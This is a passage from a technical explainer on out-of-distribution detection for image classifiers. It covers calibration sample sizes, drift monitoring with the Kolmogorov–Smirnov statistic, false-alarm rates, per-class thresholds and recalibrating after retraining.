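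A builder could therefore use the labelled sample without the agents. The default sample had 150 images, half of them outliers. This is enough to discard a detector with an AUROC of 30%, but an AUROC near 79% would have a standard error of almost four percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the Mahalanobis distance from its close rivals. The sample must also contain real outliers. In this experiment they came from the same tissue types as the test outliers, so the weights might not suit a new kind of outlier. *M3OOD* (2025) avoids such labelled calibration by using nine detectors' results on earlier pairs of datasets to predict which will do best on a new pair.

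### Signs of failure in use

A threshold is valid only while the distribution of scores for familiar inputs stays the same. A new camera or a change of season can lower those scores even when no novel class has appeared. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) found that changes in genuine recordings, as well as in fakes, set off drift alerts. It treats a high alert rate as a sign that the underlying model may need retraining.

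Dadalto and colleagues detect such drift by comparing a window of recent scores with a reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_t \left|F_{\text{recent}}(t) - F_{\text{reference}}(t)\right|$$

With 5,000 reference scores and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the gap has to exceed about 0.12 for a window of 200 inputs, or 0.04 for a window of 2,000. A test run daily at that rate has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated month-long monitoring and found that one common drift measure raised frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 samples. It warns that engineers then start to ignore or disable the alerts.

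When the scores change, people have to label some recent inputs to find the cause. These should include accepted inputs, because a missed outlier never raises an alarm. Finding misses this way takes many labels. In the base-rate example, only 35 of the 9,440 accepted inputs are novel, or about one in 270.

Alarms that cluster in a few predicted classes are another warning sign. An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide them: if four of 100 equally common classes have a rate of 50%, the overall rate is still about 5% when the other 96 average 3.1%. The cause may be a poor fit to those classes or a new class that resembles them, and labelling a few dozen flagged inputs should show which. If the cause is poor fit, a separate threshold for each predicted class can even out the rates, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ each threshold requires at least 19 calibration inputs.

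Retraining invalidates the threshold even if accuracy improves. Adding label smoothing, for example, can lower the negative energy of familiar inputs so far that the old threshold rejects nearly all of them. After any change to the weights or the image preprocessing, the builder has to recompute the class means and covariance and recalibrate the threshold. If the training recipe changes, the builder should also compare the scores again, since a different one may now be best.
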